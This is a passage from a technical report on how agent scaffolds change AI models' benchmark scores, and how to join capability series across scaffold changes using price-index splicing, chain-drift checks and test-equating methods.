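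The size of the 28-point gap is less certain than the finding that scaffolds help some models more than others. The figure excludes runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap reflects both the tools and the division of labor.

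In other experiments, changing the scaffold has reversed the order of leading models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on four scaffolds. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points on the OpenHands scaffold but lost to it by 30.2 points on the PI scaffold, a shift of 38.1 points. The standard error of that shift is about 12 points if the four scores are treated as independent. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, though this is one of the most extreme of many possible comparisons.

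The same experiment is relevant to the objection that a model needs the scaffold its developer trained it with. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT never scored highest with Codex. On two of the three benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower with DeepSeek's own scaffold than with any of the other three scaffolds. If models do better with their developer's scaffold, the advantage isn't consistent enough to appear in these results.

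Several experiments found much smaller effects. In Harness-Bench, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold on general tasks was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2 for the other, Qwen3.8-27B. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared three scaffolds with two models and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

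These small gaps don't rule out a sizable interaction between scaffold and model. Vats and Golev ran each combination once on 50 tasks. Goose trailed OpenCode by 8 points with MiniMax M2.5 and by 2 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, so the estimated interaction is 6 points. Judging by the two confidence intervals, the margin of error on that estimate is about 13 points either way.

Liu and Han have stronger evidence because they used more tasks and repeated runs. On the 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. A test of whether the gap was the same for all four models fell just short of rejecting equality (*p* = 0.06). The test did reject equality for OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B but stayed within 2 points of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. On the 45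 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A single correction for all models might be enough to link mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code on these tasks, but not to link either one to OpenCode.

Updating a scaffold may matter less than replacing it. When Liu and Han swapped Claude Code for a version released a year earlier, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of its usual range. They also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled token use with a fixed model but brought no significant gain. A maintainer still has to check each update, because changing one default can affect some models and not others.

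### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR also found a small effect when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 on ReAct and GPT-5 on Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 on Claude Code and GPT-5 on Codex, and used bootstrap resampling to estimate how often each product would outperform METR's scaffold.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, very close to the 50% expected from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement.

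The dispute continued after METR published these results. In April 2026, critics claimed that METR's chart had understated the best AI systems since Claude Code and Codex came out, because much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from those products. The critics believed METR had never tested the two products, and corrected that error after readers and METR staff pointed to the comparison. One of them still found the result hard to understand.

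METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, whereas agents attempt METR's tasks alone. For example, GPT-5 on Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were unpolished, and that prompting the agents more strongly not to give up early might improve them moderately.

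The comparison rebuts the criticism that METR's series misses a very large gain on its own tasks, but it doesn't rule out smaller gains that would still matter to a trend. For example, METR doubted that the GPT-5-Codex model on Codex would do more than twice as well as GPT-5. But at the 131-day doubling time of Time Horizon 1.1, a doubling equals more than four months of progress, and a 30% gain equals about 50 days. METR's preliminary runs also hint that its own scaffolds don't help every model equally, since Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. And a test without users can't measure how much a programmer gains from working with Claude Code, which was part of what the critics had in mind.

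### Why the results differ

Findings on how much the scaffold affects GPT-5's performance differ widely. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, its score ranges from 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% with Codex, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). METR found no gain from Codex for the same model. The leaderboard figures are observational, and the two comparisons also differ in ways that could produce both results.

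METR compared Codex with Triframe, an elaborate scaffold built for reasoning models, while the leaderboard compares Codex with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Codex could easily be much better than mini-SWE-agent and no better than Triframe. METR's explanation about interactive use can't account for the difference by itself, because agents on Terminal-Bench also work without a user.

How carefully evaluators set up a scaffold probably matters as much as its design. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR examined tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did unusually badly, and rescored correct answers that its scoring code had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. An evaluator who skips these checks will attribute setup and scoring errors to the scaffold.

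Many large gaps between scaffolds come from runs that end without an answer. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested five models on five scaffolds with medical tasks. In nine of ten comparisons on two kinds of task, the scaffolds differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how well it scored on the questions it answered under every scaffold. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points, while scores on the shared questions usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

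A fault of this kind creates an interaction when only some models trigger it. OpenHands stops a run after the model repeats the same failing action several times. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode did not continue a response that reached the maximum length. This ended 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs, 33 of which failed.

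The maintainer of a series that tracks models can fix faults like these and rerun the test, but if the series tracks products as sold, the score should reflect the faults.

Time and token limits can also create gaps. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, which penalizes a scaffold that works slowly. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, so it raised the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed, so METR concluded that the token limit was probably not an important factor.

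A scaffold's effect also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues divided the variation in their scores into four parts. On average, the model accounted for 58%, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%. Li and colleagues found that four of their five models had a different best scaffold on different benchmarks. A maintainer can therefore use published results to anticipate likely problems, but can only find out whether one number describes the scaffold's effect on every model by testing on the series' own tasks.

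### Whether newer models gain more

When a new scaffold helps some models more than others, the effect on the trend depends more on whether the gains are related to release date than on how much they vary. If they are unrelated, adding the average gain to the old scores makes individual points noisier but leaves the slope roughly right. If newer models gain more, the trend line is steeper on the new scaffold, and shifting the old line up can't make the two match.

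The evidence is mixed on whether a more complex scaffold helps weaker or stronger models more. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. They then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On repairing reported problems, the advantage of OpenCode, the more complex scaffold, shrank as models improved. On more open-ended work, such as writing an entire program, only the stronger models could make good use of OpenCode.

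In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). Starace had predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for three Anthropic models, ordered from least to most capable. It excludes the runs that the software fault affected.

| Gap in points on GAIA | Easier questions | Harder questions |
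|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

A scaffold may stop mattering once a model finds the tasks easy but still matter on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, which would explain most of these results. The benefit may also shrink partly because scores are percentages, which leaves strong models little room to gain. Either way, a maintainer who keeps adding harder tasks has no good reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

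A maintainer can check this directly by plotting each model's gain from the new scaffold against its release date and fitting a line. Suppose the gains, measured in doublings of the time horizon, rise by 0.3 per year of release date. A series with a doubling time of 131 days grows by about 2.8 doublings a year. On the new scaffold it would grow by about 3.1, so the doubling time would fall to about 118 days with no change in the models.

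A fitted slope that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't prove that the gains are equal, especially with few models or tasks. Liu and Han use a better test for gaps between scaffolds. They check whether the whole confidence interval lies within a stated limit, such as 5 points either way. A maintainer can set a similar limit for differences between models' gains and express it in calendar time. At a doubling time of 131 days, a tolerance of 30 days allows two models' gains to differ by a factor of up to 1.17.

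If the interval lies inside the limit, one link number is enough. If it extends beyond the limit on either side but still includes zero, the maintainer needs more runs. If it lies entirely outside the limit, the maintainer should first look for faults that only some models trigger. If the difference remains after those faults are fixed, a single link number would distort the history, so the maintainer has to let the correction vary between models or start a new series.

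## Joining the old and new series with an overlap splice

If a new scaffold helps every model about equally, the maintainer can join the old and new series with a single number. Price statisticians use a similar method when a new product replaces a discontinued one, and they have studied closely when it gives misleading results.

### How a price index replaces a product

A consumer price index compares each item's price with its price in an earlier month, so that improvements in quality aren't counted as inflation. When an item disappears, the statistical office needs a substitute, which may be better or worse. The standard guide to such problems is the International Monetary Fund's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025). *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a chapter drafted for the manual's 2020 edition, describes the most common solution, the overlap method.

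The office finds a month in which both items were on sale. It follows the old item's price up to that month and the new item's price afterward. Suppose an old model cost 25 in January and 28 in February. Its replacement cost 30 in February and 35 in March. The price change from January to March is

$$\frac{28}{25}\times\frac{35}{30} = \frac{35}{25}\times\frac{28}{30} = 1.307$$

The first version multiplies the old model's rise by the new model's rise. The second compares the new model's March price with the old model's January price and multiplies by the link factor, 28/30, to allow for the difference in quality. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Quality adjustment during calculation of the prices in the comparison period* gives an example where product A costs 130 yen and product B costs 160 yen in the same month, so the link factor is 130/160, or 0.8125. When B rises to 165 yen the next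 month, the bureau multiplies that price by 0.8125 and records 134.06 yen, as if A had risen from 130 yen.

The office doesn't measure quality directly, but assumes that the price gap in the overlap month equals the value of the quality difference. This is reasonable if well-informed buyers can choose freely between the two items. The Japanese bureau requires both items to be on sale at the same time under equivalent conditions. The IMF lists ways the assumption can fail. A shop may sell an improved model at the old price to attract customers, or sell off the old model at a discount. A branded drug may cost more than its generic equivalent because the two serve different groups of buyers.

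The market for AI models is an example of such a failure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that indices based on each model's own posted price fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while an index that held capability constant fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). New models entered at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed, so the price gap reflected little of the gap in quality.

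The price ratio in the overlap month sets the value of the quality difference between the old and new items in all later comparisons. Price collectors tend to keep an item until it disappears, so in that month the old item is often on clearance while the new one is at its launch price. The IMF recommends choosing an earlier month if possible. It also warns that the overlap method doesn't correct itself. When an item is only temporarily out of stock, its actual price brings the index back to the right level once it returns, but a discontinued item has no later price to correct the index.

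Offices use the same arithmetic to replace a whole sample of products. They measure the price change up to the overlap month with the old sample and the change after it with the new one. The assumption then applies to the average gap between the two samples. This case is closer to that of a capability series, because a new scaffold affects every model at once.

### Linking to show no change

An office without an overlap price might make one up, in the example by assuming that the new model already cost 35 in February. The change from January to March would then be 28/25 × 35/35, or 1.12, and the whole step from 28 to 35 would count as better quality. Statisticians call this linking to show no price change. It makes the index too low when prices are rising and too high when they are falling, and the error remains in every later month. The IMF says offices should not use it, and warns that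 automatic software can apply it without anyone noticing.

In *Bias related to the Bridged-overlap- and Link-to-Show-No-Price-Change Method*, Goldhammer, Henkel and Osiewicz of the European Central Bank demonstrated the bias with beer prices from two German online supermarkets. They treated the end of each discount as if the beer had left the market and an identical one had replaced it at full price. Quality never changed, so comparing the prices directly gave the right answer. Linking to show no change counted each discount as a price cut but ignored the return to full price, so the index drifted clearly downward over 60 days of data. The replacements were artificial, and the researchers note that their method of adjusting prices exaggerated the drift.

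A 1996 European Union regulation prohibited offices from treating the entire price difference as a difference in quality unless they could justify it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1148* (2020) replaced it but still requires rules that keep quality changes out of the index.

A maintainer can make the same mistake with a capability series. In the invented example, model X scored 40 on scaffold A and the newer model Y scored 60 on scaffold B. Suppose nobody ran either model on the other scaffold. If the maintainer rescales the new series to start at 40, this attributes all 20 points to the scaffold and erases any progress from X to Y. Publishing 40 and 60 as one series assumes instead that the scaffold contributed nothing. Price statisticians call this a direct comparison and reserve it for items of equivalent quality.

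METR used a direct comparison for the oldest part of its Time Horizon 1.1 series. It hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new horizons of later models, which amounts to a link factor of 1. METR disclosed this, and the combined trend had the same doubling time as the original, 196 days. But the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR re-estimated each fell by more than a third. If the horizons of the three older models would also have fallen in a rerun, the combined trend is somewhat too flat.

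### What a scaffold splice removes

To splice a capability series, the maintainer runs some models on both scaffolds and divides each model's new score by its old one. The average of these ratios is the link factor. The maintainer multiplies the old scores by this factor to bring them to the level of the new scaffold. The splice removes differences in tooling to isolate progress in models, much as a price index adjusts for changes in quality.

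Using the link factor assumes that tooling caused the whole gap on the overlap. This is safer in one respect than the equivalent assumption about prices, because the same model runs on both scaffolds and differences between models can't explain the gap. But the gap also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a larger token budget or a repaired scoring script. A temporary fault does the most harm, and has the same effect as a clearance price in the overlap month. Suppose a bad connection halves every score on the new scaffold during the overlap runs, and staff fix it a month later. The link factor stays at half its proper value, so every model released after the fix looks twice as good as it should compared with the old ones.

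A splice is right for a series that measures progress in models alone, but wrong for one that tracks models on the best scaffold available at the time, because it removes progress that the series should include. Suppose a maintainer changes scaffolds four times and each change lengthens every model's time horizon by 30%. Together, the splices remove a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. At a doubling time of 131 days, this equals 198 days of progress that users experienced.

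The direction of the splice also matters more for capability scores than for prices. Only the ratios in a price index have meaning, because statisticians choose its level by setting one period to 100. The level of a capability score can matter in itself, for example when a developer has promised safeguards at a score of 50. A maintainer who rescaled model Y's 60 to the level of scaffold A would publish 45, which is below that threshold. Rescaling the old scores to the new scaffold's level gives the same growth rate and leaves the newest score as an actual measurement.

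### Splicing through the old model or the new one

This invented example shows how much a splice can depend on the overlap model. X scored 40 on A and 42 on B, while Y scored 45 on A and 60 on B. Both splices below adjust X's 40 on A to the level of B and compare the result with Y's 60.

| Overlap | Link factor | X at B's level | Y on B | Progress from X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 42/40 = 1.05 | 42.0 | 60 | 43% |
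| Model Y | 60/45 = 1.33 | 53.3 | 60 | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of the two | 1.18 | 47.3 | 60 | 27% |

Splicing through X gives the progress measured on the new scaffold, from 42 to 60, while splicing through Y gives the progress measured on the old one, from 40 to 45. Taking the geometric mean of the two results is equivalent to giving each model the geometric mean of its own two scores. Averaging the splices therefore changes what the series measures to the models' performance averaged over two scaffolds, one of the targets a maintainer could have chosen at the start.

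Price statisticians face a similar choice when shoppers change what they buy. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains it with a basket of three apples, two bananas and an orange that costs £2 in January and £2.20 in February. The measured price rise depends on which period's quantities go into the basket. A Laspeyres index uses quantities from the first period, and a Paasche index uses those from the later period. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two.

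The comparison between scaffolds and price indexes is this report's own analogy. If we treat the scaffold as the basket, splicing through Y resembles a Laspeyres index because it measures progress with the old scaffold. Splicing through X resembles a Paasche index, and the average resembles a Fisher index. *The Ottawa Group after 30 Years*, a history of price index research, prefers the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean, which can give an index that doesn't return to 1 when one measures the change forward and then backward. The geometric mean avoids this problem for scaffolds too.

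The analogy also has limits. A Laspeyres index usually shows more inflation than a Paasche index because shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. In the scaffold example, the old scaffold corresponds to the Laspeyres basket but shows less change, as one would expect if developers design new scaffolds to suit new models. Economic theory gives reasons to think the true change in the cost of living lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures, but no similar theory places true progress in AI models between 12.5% and 43%. The average gives the two scaffolds equal weight, but a maintainer who publishes only 27% hides the gap between their results.

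### METR's change of platform

When METR moved from its own Vivaria platform to Inspect, it ran five models on both, using the original tasks. It didn't calculate a link factor, but readers can calculate one from the horizons it published.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Inspect ÷ Vivaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 |
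| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 |

The natural way to average ratios is to average their logarithms. The mean of the five natural logarithms is −0.067, which gives a geometric mean ratio of 0.94. An arithmetic mean would give 0.96 for the move from Vivaria to Inspect and 1.10 for the move back. The product of these is 1.06, so switching to Inspect and back would appear to lengthen every horizon by 6%.

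The logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.269, and dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.120. With only five models, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, so the link factor could plausibly lie between 0.67 and 1.31.

At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 0.94 equals a loss of about 13 days of progress. The interval extends from a loss of 76 days to a gain of 51. The average effect of the new platform was therefore small, as METR concluded, but five models are too few to estimate it to within a month. A maintainer who used only one overlap model could have made a large error. The link factor would have been 0.65 with GPT-4o and 1.34 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of 137 days.

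Some of this variation is noise. METR's confidence intervals don't measure how much, because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both platforms used the same tasks. The paired tests favored Vivaria for GPT-4o and o3 but showed no significant difference for the other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratio was 1.34.

METR also compared Vivaria and Inspect on each task across the five models. Vivaria gave higher scores on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic pattern. It thinks GPT-4o and o3 probably account for Vivaria's lead, which would be harder to correct than a fault in a few tasks.

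METR then ran three of the models on the new tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 6 minutes on Vivaria to 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 57, and o3's rose from 116 to 119. The geometric mean of the Inspect-to-Vivaria ratios is 0.95, although rounding to whole minutes makes GPT-4o's ratio very imprecise. On the old tasks, the same three models had a mean ratio of 0.83. The link factor may depend on the tasks, or the 0.83 may be partly noise. Either way, a maintainer who changes tasks and scaffold together should estimate the link factor on the new tasks.

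METR mostly avoided the need for a link by rerunning older models. It could not rerun o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 because their developer had withdrawn them. Its only scores for these two models on the new tasks came from Vivaria, and it put those scores into the new series unchanged. Multiplying them by 0.94 would have made little difference, and the interval is too wide to show that doing so would have been an improvement.

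The interval assumes that the models' ratios vary randomly around a common value. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, has the lowest ratio, which might be chance or a sign that newer models gained more from the move. If newer models did gain more, the link would have to change the slope of the series as well as its level, which some test equating methods allow.

### Chain-linking and chain drift

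A series that lasts for years may go through several scaffolds. Chain-linking joins each version to the next and multiplies the link factors. If the link from scaffold A to scaffold B is 1.2 and the link from B to scaffold C is 1.1, multiplying a score on A by 1.32 puts it on C's level. The maintainer doesn't have to run A and C at the same time, which helps if A no longer works when C is introduced.

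Small errors can build up over repeated splices. Suppose the maintainer switches from A to B with a link factor of 1.2, and later returns to A because B has become too expensive. By then the overlap consists of newer models, and the link factor from B to A comes out at 0.9. Together, the two factors multiply the original values by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. A model that first had a 50-minute horizon on A now appears in the series at 54 minutes, also on A, although nobody has rerun it. The second factor would have to be 1/1.2, or about 0.83, to return the series to its original level.

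Price statisticians call this chain drift. *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) describes a test that the economist Correa Walsh proposed in 1901. The test is to add an artificial last period in which all prices and quantities return to their starting values, and check whether the links multiply to 1. A maintainer can apply the test to scaffolds by running a few current models on the original version and comparing the direct link with the chained one.

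Noise and model–scaffold interactions can both cause drift. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the standard error after four links is twice that of one. If each link were as uncertain as the one between Vivaria and Inspect, the margin of error would grow from about 63 days to about 126. Interactions, however, can bias every link in the same direction. Suppose each new scaffold lengthens the horizons of current models by 30% but those of older models by only 10%. If a maintainer estimates every link on current models, each switch raises the old scores too much and flattens the trend further.

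Systematic drift can be severe in supermarket data. Feenstra and Shapiro (2003), in *High-Frequency Substitution and the Measurement of Price Indexes*, studied weekly sales of 316 varieties of canned tuna in 690 American stores. They used the Törnqvist index, a geometric average of price changes that weights each product by its average share of spending in the two periods. In one example with two products from one store, prices in the last week of June 1993 were the same as in the first week of January. Between those two weeks, an index that compared each week directly with 1992 rose by 3%, while the chained version, which multiplied the week-to-week changes, rose by 57%.

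The cause was the timing of purchases. Stores often advertised a sale only in its last week, when shoppers stocked up. The index therefore gave little weight to the price cut at the start of the sale, when purchases were ordinary, and much more to the return to full price, which followed a week of heavy buying. As a result, these sales pushed the chained index up.

The example is extreme. Across all the stores, the chained index averaged 1.007 in 1993, compared with 0.964 for the direct one, and the chained index was higher in seven of ten regions. Drift can also go downward. Diewert gives an example in which a product goes on sale at half price and shoppers then buy very little of it for a period because they have stocked up. Prices end where they began, but a chained Laspeyres index finishes at 1.87 and a chained Fisher index at 0.98. The Fisher index averages the two kinds of basket, which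 removes most but not all of the drift.

An AI series has far fewer links than a weekly price index. The two tuna products went through 24 links in less than six months, while a maintainer might change scaffolds once a year. For the first few switches, an imprecise link is likely to add more error than accumulated drift. Systematic drift is still worth checking for because extra runs on current models won't reduce it.

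### Averaging over every route

The simplest protection against chain drift is to link every version directly to the first one. Feenstra and Shapiro recommend this kind of fixed base for high-frequency price data. Diewert points out that the result then depends on the choice of base period, and that fewer products can be matched with it as time passes. A capability series has the same matching problem because old scaffolds stop working and developers withdraw old models.

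Many statistical offices now use a multilateral method, which compares several periods at once. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert, 2025) recommends such methods for sales data because they deal with both chain drift and the lack of matching products. GEKS, named after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc, is widely used. To compare January with May with GEKS, the ONS calculates the price change through each month in its data, such as January to March and then March to May, and takes the geometric mean of all the routes. A product that first appears in April can influence the result through the route that uses April.

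For *n* scaffold versions, with $L_{ab}$ as the direct link factor from version *a* to version *b*, the GEKS link from *a* to *c* is

$$G_{ac} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} L_{ab}\,L_{bc}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the direct links are 1.2 from A to B, 1.1 from B to C and 1.25 from A to C. Chaining the first two gives 1.32 from A to C, not 1.25. GEKS takes the geometric mean of three routes from A to C. The routes through A and through C are both the direct link of 1.25, and the route through B gives 1.32, so the mean is 1.273. The same calculation gives 1.178 from A to B and 1.080 from B to C. These multiply to 1.273, so every route between two versions now gives the same link.

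GEKS makes the links consistent, but it needs more of them than a chain does. Supermarkets record their sales anyway, whereas a maintainer has to pay for the runs behind every direct link. Three versions need three links instead of two, and five versions need ten instead of four, although a model that runs on all five contributes to all ten links. GEKS is useful when models come and go, so that each pair of versions has a different overlap. If every link used the same models and tasks, with geometric means, the links would already agree and GEKS would change nothing.

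GEKS doesn't completely remove drift from a series that keeps growing. The ONS averages over a 25-month window, moves the window forward each month and splices the new results to the old ones. This brings back some drift, which a longer window reduces. The ONS was already using the method for rail fares and second-hand cars when it scheduled the change for groceries from March 2026.

A more serious limitation arises when products improve quickly. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024), in *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, examined chained indices at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Each link compares prices at the average quality of the products then on sale. As products improve, that average changes, and the index counts part of the quality change as a price change. GEKS has the same flaw because most of its routes between two periods pass through a third,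 which has a different average quality. In scanner data for six types of electronic goods, chained indices for cutting-edge products such as televisions and computers fell faster than a benchmark that fits all periods together. The difference tended to be small for older technologies such as calculators.

If each link between scaffolds uses only the newest models, the reference point moves up with every new scaffold, and averaging over more routes doesn't prevent this. Including one or two older models in every overlap would help, for as long as their developers offer them.

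### What hedonic adjustment would require

All these methods infer the value of quality from prices in an overlap. An office can also estimate that value from the product's features. For example, the IMF describes a laptop whose standard memory grows from 8 to 12 gigabytes while its price stays at $899.99. If the extra memory used to cost $70, the comparable old price is $969.99, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 7.2%. The Statistics Bureau of Japan generally counts only half the price of a feature that becomes standard, because the feature then costs less to supply and buyers can no longer refuse it.

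The equivalent for a scaffold is to add one new component, such as a search tool, to the old version and measure the gain. This works for a small update. For a larger one, the separate gains may not add up to the total gain. For example, a planner might help only when the agent also has a memory to store the plan.

Hedonic adjustment values many features at once with a regression. The Japanese bureau uses it for televisions, cameras and personal computers. For scaffolds, the regression could take the form

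$$\log h_{ma} = M_m + \sum_k b_k z_{ka} + \text{noise}$$

Here $h_{ma}$ is the time horizon of model *m* on scaffold *a*, $M_m$ is the model's own effect, $z_{ka}$ is the amount of feature *k* in the scaffold, and $b_k$ is the effect per unit of that feature. The link factor from A to B would be the exponential of $\sum_k b_k(z_{kB} - z_{kA})$. A maintainer could calculate it even if no model had run on both scaffolds, which would be useful when the old scaffold no longer works.

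The data for this don't exist yet. Computer makers list memory and processor speed in standard units, but there is no agreed unit for the quality of a prompt or a memory system. The regression also needs many more scaffolds than features. The seven scaffolds in Harness-Bench are too few to separate the effects of more than six features, however many models ran on them. Leaderboards contain more scaffolds, but a feature's estimated value there could reflect the efforts of a strong team that used it. By comparison, Zhu had 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 AI models.

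The estimates were unstable even with that much data. The estimated price of extra capability roughly halved between the first and last parts of the period. Zhu also tested the effect of removing six of the ten benchmarks that anchored the capability scale, because models appeared to have seen their questions in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one statistical treatment the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from about 53% a year to about 30%. Hedonic regressions and link factors both depend on the distances between models as well as their order.

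The equation for scaffolds also assumes that a feature has the same effect on every model. If a tool helps Claude but hinders Kimi, no single value of $b_k$ fits both, and estimating a separate value for each model would require far more data. A maintainer who can still run the old scaffold will learn more by running several models on both scaffolds than by fitting a regression on scaffold features.

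## Linking scores with the methods of test equating

An overlap splice multiplies every old score by the same number, so it can't correct for a scaffold that helps newer models more than older ones. Testing bodies have methods that correct for this kind of uneven effect. A large exam appears in many versions, called forms, and some are harder than others. Equating adjusts the scores so that a candidate's result doesn't depend on which form they took. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes equating as the strictest kind of linking, the general term for relating scores on one test to scores on another.

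### What equating requires

The psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed that, after equating, candidates of any given ability should have no reason to prefer one form of a test over the other. This condition, called equity, taken literally requires the whole distribution of their scores to be the same on both forms. This is so strict that psychometricians sometimes call equating either impossible or unnecessary, and many require only equal average scores at each ability level.

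*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) studied another condition, that every group of test-takers should give the same conversion. Its full list of conditions also includes equity, symmetry, equal reliability and a shared construct (both forms measure the same ability). *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on the list, regards equal reliability as more of a convenience and points out that Lord didn't require it. Moses draws on later work, including Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan's, and adds equal conditions of measurement.

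| Condition | Meaning for a capability series | Does it survive a change of scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both versions measure the same ability | Only if the model still makes the decisions that the tasks are meant to test |
| Equal conditions | Instructions, time limits, aids and scoring are the same | No, because the scaffold sets most of these |
| Equal and high reliability | Repeated measurements agree equally well on both versions | Perhaps; repeated runs on both scaffolds can show |
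| Equity | Models of equal ability can expect the same converted score on either version | Only if the scaffold doesn't favor some of them |
| Population invariance | Any group of models gives the same conversion | Only if old and new models, and different developers' models, gain equally |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | Yes, if the maintainer chooses a symmetric method |

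A new scaffold keeps the tasks but changes the conditions, so it is more like moving an exam from paper to computer than introducing a new form, which has different questions under the same conditions. Moses doesn't expect linking to make scores interchangeable between versions taken under different conditions. A maintainer can use converted scores to compare groups of models or fit a trend, but shouldn't use a converted score to decide whether a particular model has crossed a safety threshold.

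Dorans and Holland's measure of population invariance shows how much the conversion depends on the group. For an old score *x*, let $e(x)$ be the conversion estimated from all models and $e_g(x)$ the one from group *g*, which contains a share $w_g$ of the models. Then

$$\text{RMSD}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,[e_g(x)-e(x)]^2}}{s_B}$$

where $s_B$ is the standard deviation of scores on the new version. In the invented example, scaffold B added 2 points to model X's score and 15 to model Y's. Suppose X and Y each represent a group of equal size. The average conversion adds 8.5 points, which is 6.5 points wrong for either group. If scores on B have a standard deviation of 10, the measure is 0.65. Moses relays a warning from Kolen and Brennan that such averages can hide how far apart two groups are, so it is worth reporting the 13-point difference as well.

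### Shared models, equivalent groups or shared tasks

To compare two forms of a test, a testing body has to separate the difficulty of the forms from the ability of the test takers. The simplest design gives both forms to the same people. Practice and fatigue can distort the second set of scores, so testers often have half the group take the forms in the opposite order. A model normally starts each run with no memory of the previous one, so the order doesn't matter unless the developer alters the model between runs or the scaffold saves notes. METR used this same-group design when it ran five models on both Vivaria and Inspect.

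A testing body can also assign the forms at random to two large groups, which should then have nearly the same average ability. This is impractical for a capability series because there are too few models. Also, if old models have run only on the old scaffold and new models only on the new one, the two groups differ in ability.

When the groups differ, exam boards often include the same anchor questions in both forms. Better results on the anchors indicate a more able group, and any remaining difference in scores reflects the difficulty of the forms. The tasks stay the same after a scaffold change, but they don't work as anchors because the method assumes that both groups answered the shared questions under the same conditions. In the invented example, model X scored 40 on scaffold A and model Y scored 60 on scaffold B. An analyst who used the tasks as anchors would attribute all 20 points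 to the models' ability, because a scaffold that makes every task easier raises anchor scores just as a better model would.

Shared tasks can therefore link scores only for combinations of model and scaffold, and only if the new scaffold leaves the tasks' relative difficulty unchanged. That may be enough for a series that tracks models on the best scaffold available at the time. To track models alone, the maintainer needs scores from models that ran on both scaffolds.

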